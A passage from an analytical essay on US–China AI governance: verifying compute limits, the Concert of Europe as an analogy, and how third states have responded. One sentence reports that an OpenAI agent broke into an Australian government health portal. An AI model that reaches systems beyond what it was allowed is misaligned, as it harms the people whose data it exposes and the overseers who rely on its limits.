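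A deal is sturdier when the penalty for cheating is harsher and governments care more about the future. In the same example, if a penalty such as the loss of market access lowered P to 0, the rival would have eight periods to find the cheating. If instead the government cared less about the future, with δ at 0.8, the rival would have only three. Random checks can be enough, because detection doesn't need to be certain. If inspectors have a fixed chance of finding the violation in each period, restraint is the better choice when that chance is at least (1 − δ)(T − R)/[δ(R − P)], or one in nine with the original numbers.

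An agreement with a known end date is weaker, because a country that cheats in the last period has no future cooperation to lose. Such an agreement needs a realistic prospect of renewal.

The model assumes that a cheater is worse off once its rival finds out. This might be wrong for AI, because a few months of secret training could produce a system that speeds up further research and gives the cheater a lasting lead. Suppose the cheater receives L per period after discovery instead of P. If L is 2.5, the rival has only two periods to find the violation. If L is 3 or more, the cheater gets more than R before discovery and at least R afterwards, so threatening to end the deal cannot deter it. If a country needs three periods of secret training to secure such a lead, its rival must find the project before the third period ends, and the six-period limit no longer matters.

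Whether AI can give anyone such a lead is uncertain. If the other side could soon catch up, L would fall back towards P and the original condition would apply again. But a government that believes it could gain a lasting lead has the same reason to cheat, even if it is wrong, and its rival has the same reason to refuse to sign.

### What held the Concert of Europe together

The great powers of nineteenth-century Europe also had nobody above them to enforce their agreements. Slantchev's *Territory and Commitment* (2005) explains the Concert of Europe as a "self-enforcing equilibrium", an arrangement in which no member gains by changing its behaviour while the others keep to theirs. In his account, it needed no overarching principle, formal organisation or system of collective security.

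Slantchev argues that a state leaves a settlement alone either because it is satisfied with its share or because others deter it. A threat deters only if the state making it would benefit from carrying it out and could do enough damage. The Congress of Vienna redrew the map so that any large change would hurt several powers, which together were strong enough to resist it. Each great power's gains also roughly matched its military strength, so the strongest had little reason to fight for more. The eighteenth-century order that followed the peace of Utrecht lacked this quality, which led to almost constant warfare.

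Other scholars give more credit to the powers' deliberate management of their relations or to a change in what they wanted. Slantchev thinks neither was needed, because the same selfish governments behaved differently under a better settlement. If he is right, Washington and Beijing could keep a deal without trusting or liking each other.

The proposals would have to reproduce the incentives that sustained the Vienna settlement of 1815, which would be harder with AI. Violations could be harder to detect, because a company might secretly train a model, while an army cannot secretly occupy a province. A state that challenged the Vienna settlement also faced several opponents, whereas a state that cheats on a two-power deal faces only one, which may be the weaker by the time it discovers the cheating. Terms that match each country's strength today could soon be out of date. The Concert of Europe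 could absorb territorial changes that left the basic incentives intact, but an AI agreement would probably need scheduled renegotiation to adapt in the same way.

Slantchev also expects states to probe a settlement occasionally to learn whether the others will still defend it. A minor breach of an AI agreement might be such a probe, which is a reason to answer it firmly without ending the deal.

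### What each side could check

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of them and they are harder to hide than code or data. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that declared work is genuine and permitted, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. The table compares the main methods.

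| Method | What it can detect | How ready it is | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared owner or site | Feasible for new chips, with gaps for old ones | How much computing power a country has, and where |
| Location checks by signal delay | Chips that cannot show they are at the declared site | New | Location only |
| Satellite images | Large hidden data centres | Usable now | Only what is visible from above |
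| On-site inspections | Undeclared chips and tampering | Usable now, given access | The site's layout and security, perhaps more |
| Network taps and power sensors in monitored data centres | Work that differs from what the operator declared | In development | Little if the analysis stays confidential, models and data if it leaks |
| Devices on chips | What each chip has computed | Years away | Little if the security works, almost everything if it fails |
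| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that enough staff know about | Quick to start, of uncertain reliability | Whatever staff disclose |

A registry is practical because so few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and that only three firms make the memory they need. Chips already sold are harder to follow. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A registry would give a rival a list of possible military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were.

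Trusted servers can confirm a chip's location remotely by measuring how quickly the chip replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 100 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive, and video tours directed by a remote auditor as better established but more invasive.

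Inspectors could begin work at once if governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But an inspector cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Experts faced a similar problem under the INF Treaty, which banned only one of two missiles that looked the same from the outside. They told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable instrument for detecting harm in advance.

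In a monitored data centre, devices attached to the machines would record a sample of the data passing between them, or the power they use. Inspectors could then rerun random parts of a declared training run on separate computers and check whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler device on the link between the data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would still have to interpret the raw evidence it supplied.

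Software can also recognise AI training from a computer's power and network use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that one such system was 95 percent accurate across ten model designs when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested what happens when an operator disguises the work.

Devices on chips would give the most complete record. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take between eighteen months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Beijing and Washington would also each have to trust the other country's chips to report accurately on themselves. Baker and colleagues add that if a flaw appeared after manufacture, the chips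 might need replacing. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Ansari finds that the hardware that treaties would most need is the least mature. He thinks chips need only show whether they have been tampered with, as IAEA seals do, rather than resist every attack. That standard is easier to meet, but it requires someone to inspect the chips in person.

Whistleblowers could report violations without any new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, and a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could use a small, closely watched team, and that AI may reduce the number of staff a project needs. Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States, because a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to American inspectors would take an enormous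 risk.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

A good verification scheme shows that a country is following the rules and, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses, protects both sides' most important secrets. Its report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), proposes installing single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked, where computers could test sensitive material without disclosing it.

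Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals might share a building for testing AI models. The inspecting country supplies and guards the computers, so it knows nobody has rigged the tests. The inspected country controls everything that leaves, so it knows nobody is stealing its models. The only output might be "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has run a small confidential test of this kind with Anthropic, although a willing company is a much easier partner than a rival state.

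*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would fit existing machines and could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. No confidential data would leave the site, even in encrypted form. But the system is still only a design, and it would need guards and inspectors to make sure nobody rewired it.

According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the 2025 report, verification could be possible for data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The report itself predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons. The presidents' understanding in Shenzhen about keeping humans involved in major military operations falls in this more difficult area. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep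 humans in charge of military AI*.

### Better algorithms and shrinking data centres

A limit on computing power loses its effect as algorithms improve, perhaps much faster than MIRI's draft assumed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A hundredfold fall would take about four years at the draft's figure of 3, but only about thirteen and a half months at 60.

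The search for hidden data centres would get harder first, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a twelve-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a country hiding a site could also defeat methods that work on ordinary ones.

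The time available to detect a violation, k in the model, depends on where the agreement sets its limit on training computation. Ten thousand H100s running at half their theoretical speed perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second. They would pass the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft in about 28 hours, before anyone could act on a satellite image. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which the same chips would take about three years to reach. But if algorithms became sixty times more efficient in a year, a model that now needs 10²⁷ operations would take only nineteen days to train on those chips a year later, leaving far less time for detection.

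Barnett recommends lowering the limits as algorithms improve. If each country had a veto, every reduction could end in deadlock, so it would be safer for the limits to fall automatically each year unless both countries agreed to keep them. Barnett and MIRI's draft also both propose limits on research, which would be harder to verify. Inspectors could interview the few people able to make major advances, but a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its secret laboratories too.

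Testing what models can do would avoid the need for a computing limit, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods says that abilities are still advancing faster than evaluators can test them. A country also cannot easily undo a violation. The largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, so even a government that had deleted a forbidden model could not prove that no copy remained.

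Barnett works at MIRI and builds on its draft, so he wants to stop dangerous models altogether. Baker and colleagues, whose aim is more modest, doubt that any agreement could hold back a given ability forever. They want verification to show what the newest models can do while there is still time to prepare defences. A temporary agreement could achieve this, provided both countries expected to renew it for long enough to keep cheating unattractive.

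### From suspicion to penalty

Koopmanschap and Barten discuss how to detect violations but leave open how the other country should respond. Baker and colleagues list possible penalties, including matching the violation, imposing sanctions and, at the extreme, attacking the facilities. When the evidence is ambiguous, they suggest first asking for an explanation, then conducting a focused investigation, temporarily shutting down the suspect computers, or imposing a partial penalty. Without such intermediate steps, a false alarm could end an agreement that both countries had kept. Once the incident channel is working, the countries might use it to ask for explanations.

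The INF Treaty shows how long a dispute can last when nobody has the authority to settle it. In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and Moscow denied it. The treaty's joint commission could only discuss the charge, and the United States withdrew in 2019. A dispute over AI could not safely last five years, because the computing needed for a forbidden model would fall more than two-hundredfold in that time, even at Barnett's slowest rate.

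## What happens to states outside the pair, and how have they answered?

Even if Washington and Beijing both kept an AI agreement, it could fail because of other countries. Some governments might reject the rules as illegitimate because they had no part in making them, and some might make the agreement less effective by supplying models or chips outside it. The two problems are connected because a government that thinks the rules are unfair has less reason to help enforce them.

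### What great powers owe other states

Bull thought a state needed more than strength to be a great power. Other states also had to recognise that it had special rights and duties, and it had to take those duties into account in its own policies. *The Anarchical Society* describes how great powers could support order, but Bull did not mean that they always do. On this view a great power holds its privileges in return for supporting order, and its claim to them weakens if it stops doing so.

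Arrangements between great powers to preserve peace can be unfair to other states. Hoffmann (1986), in *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations*, reports that Bull counted the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the superpowers' arrangements of this kind, although he did not think them always just. Bull also held that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons must sometimes come before demands for a more equal distribution of power. Supporters of joint US–China control of the most dangerous AI models can make the same argument. An engineered pandemic would kill people in Kenya as well as in the United States and China, so Kenyans would gain if the two governments prevented it, even without consulting them.

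The argument works only if the two governments provide the protection. As *Bull's Political Vision* (2017) notes, Bull saw that great powers can undermine order as well as sustain it, and he came to doubt the superpowers of his day. In "The Great Irresponsibles?", published in 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he questioned whether Washington and Moscow still met the duties that came with their rank. In 1983 lectures that Hoffmann quotes, he advised states to seek the widest possible consensus and act on it for the common good, but added that states are "rightly suspected when they purport to act on behalf of the international community".

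Simpson (2004), in *Great powers and outlaw states*, treats the same privilege as a matter of law. International law rests on the equality of states, but since the early nineteenth century it has also given great powers extra rights, which Simpson calls "legalised hegemony", and singled out "outlaw states" for special regulation. MIRI's draft AI treaty would create a similar outlaw category by letting members act against countries that stay outside it. Simpson (2013), in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, discusses after the Iraq War when to constrain hegemony and when to promote it for some overriding political purpose. Preventing an AI catastrophe is an obvious candidate, but so was removing the hidden weapons that Washington wrongly expected to find in Iraq.

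Under legalised hegemony, the lower-ranked states have at least signed the agreement that gives the great powers special rights. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Australia led the smaller countries' opposition to the Security Council veto. The great powers made it clear that there would be no United Nations without the veto. The other states signed under pressure, but they got elected seats on the Council and a General Assembly where every state has one vote. Third states have signed nothing in the US–China talks on AI. That is tolerable while the two governments only exchange information, but it would not be if they began to decide which models other countries could have.

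### Could the two govern AI without the others?

The United States and China have most of what an agreement on the newest models would need to cover. *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a June 2026 collection of short essays from ChinaFile, cites a Stanford index in which American companies have a narrow lead over Chinese ones, although one contributor thinks the gap is widening. Developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral and the Emirati company G42, are further behind.

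Computing power is about as concentrated. In 2025 Epoch AI found that roughly three-quarters of the computing power in its survey of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 percent was in China, though the survey covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers. If the two governments agreed to delay the next generation of models, probably no one else could build it first.

The delay would be temporary. As algorithms improve, more countries will be able to train models as capable as today's best, and people everywhere already have copies of open models. An agreement between two countries could therefore control only the newest abilities, and only for some years.

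Enforcing it would require help from other states even in those first years, because Chinese companies rent a good deal of their computing power abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented overseas capacity could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Inspectors who visited only American and Chinese data centres would miss this overseas capacity.

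The chips also depend on suppliers outside the United States and China. Besides TSMC in Taiwan, these include SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, two of the three companies that make memory for advanced AI processors. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Any of these suppliers could delay an agreement to track or limit chips, and in theory their governments could demand a say in return for cooperating.

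The supplier states would find it hard to use this power against Washington. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington legal grounds to restrict where they are sold. The Dutch government has already restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure. The supplier states can probably do more to shape an agreement that needs their active help than to stop one they dislike.

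Some third states also have their own AI rules. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by GCSP, a security institute in Geneva, notes that South Korea's AI law uses about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point for advanced systems. The limit in MIRI's draft treaty is a hundred times lower. If Washington and Beijing applied that limit to every country, they would forbid models that South Korea's parliament had chosen to permit under supervision.

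### Three events of 2026

Three events in 2026 affected other countries without giving them a say. None was a joint act by the United States and China.

The first was the breach Australia reported, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal. Australia is a close American ally, but nothing announced about the US–China incident channel would entitle it to a warning.

The second was Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under American export controls, which cut off foreign nationals in June. Other countries had already found that they could not count on access to such models. A ChinaFile contributor wrote in June that the European Union's cybersecurity agency had only the week before received an invitation to use the first Mythos model, which was announced in April. Chinese officials had also asked for access, without success. China was in the same position as everyone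 else outside the United States on this model, despite being one of the two leading AI powers.

The third event was the American chip rule of 16 November, which targeted Chinese companies that train their models in data centres abroad (The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Officials decide each case partly by how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with the Commerce Department.

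The rule also covers remote use. An overseas data centre needs a licence before it gives a company with headquarters in China or Macau access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing their own access to American chips. Renting this computing power to Chinese companies had previously been legal.

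Chips bound for American companies are exempt if exporters meet reporting requirements. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The five governments have 60 days to comment on the rule, like any member of the public. It took effect before the comment period ended, on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

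Bull's term "primacy" fits the chip rule better than condominium or concert does. It describes a great power that has clear influence over lesser states without threatening them militarily or violating their sovereignty, as the United States had in NATO. Washington has primacy over these five countries because they need its chips. China had no say in the rule and was its main target.

### What the affected governments replied

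Neither Singapore nor Malaysia replied defiantly. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but would help American officials check how companies there use their chips. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Most of the chips never enter the country. Within two days, the two governments had agreed to work on arrangements for trusted users.

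Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should comply, although he was unsure how the rule would affect their financing. Malaysia has attracted almost $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose from a dispute with the supplier.

Both governments complied with a decision they had not made. Their compliance is evidence that the American government has power over them, but not that they accept its right to decide. A joint US–China rule would leave such countries with even fewer options, because they could no longer turn to Chinese suppliers when Washington refused them a licence.

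Trump called his October 2025 meeting with Xi the "G2". Other leaders have objected to exclusion more openly when speaking in general terms. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together and said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

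A coalition of middle powers could pool computing power, test models together and share incident reports. If it included the Netherlands and South Korea, it could also bargain as a group over chips. But these countries want different things. Singapore wants reliable access to Nvidia's products, South Korea wants to sell memory chips, and Canada wants more independence from the United States. Many of the countries with the most to offer have instead joined a US-led group.

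That group is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as signatories of the group's declaration. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed. The State Department announced the declaration on 15 November, and the next day the Commerce Department put Singapore on its list of risky destinations. Singapore's membership evidently brought it no warning or exemption that it could discuss publicly.

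### China's new organisation

China offers a group of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global body for AI cooperation and warned that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep the technology to themselves. *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (Dzodin, 2025) recounts this approvingly. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Indonesia also signed, so two of the five countries in the November chip rule belong to China's organisation, and membership did not protect them either.

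The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union joined, but argues that WAICO can influence how countries use AI without authority over them. That is plausible if WAICO trains officials and engineers and helps governments choose systems. Such influence would not let it restrain an American or Chinese laboratory.

The organisation's founding membership has grown to 38, and China became the first country to ratify the agreement, in early November, according to Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The foreign ministry spokesperson they quote described the organisation as still in preparation. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so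 Klerk.ru may have confused the two.

Members have nonetheless met in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's delegates there asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, and criticised technology restrictions. GCSP's commentary finds the same priority in India and much of the Global South, where governments ask who can use advanced models and on what terms. Washington and Beijing mostly discuss how to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. The Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed both interests by promising peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and a wider AI agreement might need a similar bargain.

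### The United Nations and Washington's objections

Every country already has a seat in the UN's bodies on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue at which governments and others discuss AI policy. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

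When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach. In September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. In its AI Action Plan, the administration also complained that such bodies favoured burdensome regulation and gave Chinese companies too much influence over standards.

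These objections are weak against a panel that can only publish reports, but they would be stronger against a UN regulator. A body of 193 members would be a poor place to share details of a new cyberattack, and most of its votes would belong to governments with no experience of running advanced models. But the American refusal also has a drawback. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects China to gain influence in international organisations as Washington dismisses global governance, although the organisations may lose influence. He thinks the hardest problems need the direct involvement of both countries.

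| Body | United States | China | What it does | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI Dialogue | Member | Member | Exchanges views on AI risks and benefits | No co-management |
| Pax Silica | Leader | Outside | Protects supply chains | None; one power leads |
| WAICO | Invited | Initiator and host | Promotes cooperation and training | Not specified |
| UN scientific panel | Voted against the appointments | Voted for them | Publishes scientific reports | No co-management |
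| UN Global Dialogue | Rejects UN control of AI | Wants a central UN role | Holds discussions open to all states | No co-management |

### How Beijing can support both

China backs both the UN and the bilateral dialogue, sometimes in one statement. After the September summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called talks with the United States an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. WAICO is also supposed to work with the UN as its main platform.

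China can consistently hold bilateral talks with the United States and support the UN and WAICO, as long as the talks make no rules for other states. The talks give China information about American AI and the status of Washington's equal. The UN gives China a larger audience, many sympathetic votes and a veto in the Security Council, and WAICO lets it lead. China can also use its support for the UN to answer the charge that it wants to run the world with the United States.

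In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Beijing risked little by making the offer, since Trump was unlikely to accept, and it let China present itself as the more open of the two countries. Asked about Pax Silica the same month, another foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI.

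If Beijing and Washington agreed on which models nobody may release, Beijing would find it harder to hold both positions. It would be helping to run the kind of exclusive arrangement it criticises, and WAICO's members could reasonably ask why nobody had consulted them.

### Can two start and let others join?

People who want the two powers to go first reply that somebody has to begin, and that a small group can act before a large one has agreed on an agenda. Kissinger and Allison planned for a wider agency to come later, and MIRI's draft provides for new members to join later. GCSP's commentary similarly argues that states rarely start with a complete regime for a new technology, and that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from narrow, practical measures.

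These examples are better evidence for starting with few subjects than for starting with few countries. More than fifty states attended the 1944 Chicago conference that founded modern aviation law, and twelve attended the first international conference on quarantine in 1851. The commentary draws on rules from Brazil, South Korea, the UAE, India and the EU, and it does not propose that Washington and Beijing write the rules for other countries. A larger group could just as well take up its short list of risks.

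The better argument for limiting a deal to the United States and China is speed. If a dangerous model were a few months away, everyone would benefit from a deal between the governments whose companies could build it, and there would be no reason to wait for states such as Brazil to sign. That would justify an emergency measure, but the two founders may grow used to their privileges, so good intentions are not enough to ensure that they keep a promise to share power later.

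The UN Charter shows how such a promise can fail. To reassure states that disliked the veto, its drafters required the General Assembly to consider a conference on revising the Charter by its tenth annual session. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold one at an "appropriate time", and it never has. Any change would still have needed the consent of all five permanent members, so setting a date was not enough. Intelsat's promise of renegotiation worked better because the United States needed the other members' telephone traffic and cooperation, which gave it reason to accept a smaller vote.

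A credible US–China promise would therefore set out the terms of entry from the start and would not let either founder veto a state that met them. It could also provide that the founders' special powers expire after a few years unless the wider membership renews them. Washington and Beijing might still ignore the expiry date, so other states would need to keep control of something both want. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could agree to help track chips for a limited period, and renew only if the founders had opened the body to others. They would have to act together, since Washington could pressure any one of them separately.

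The two governments could also show good faith before they share any power. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states adopted a convention that requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify other countries it might affect. Washington and Beijing could similarly commit to warning third countries about serious AI incidents. Each government would still make its own decisions, and the commitment would cover cases like Australia's, which the bilateral channel does not.
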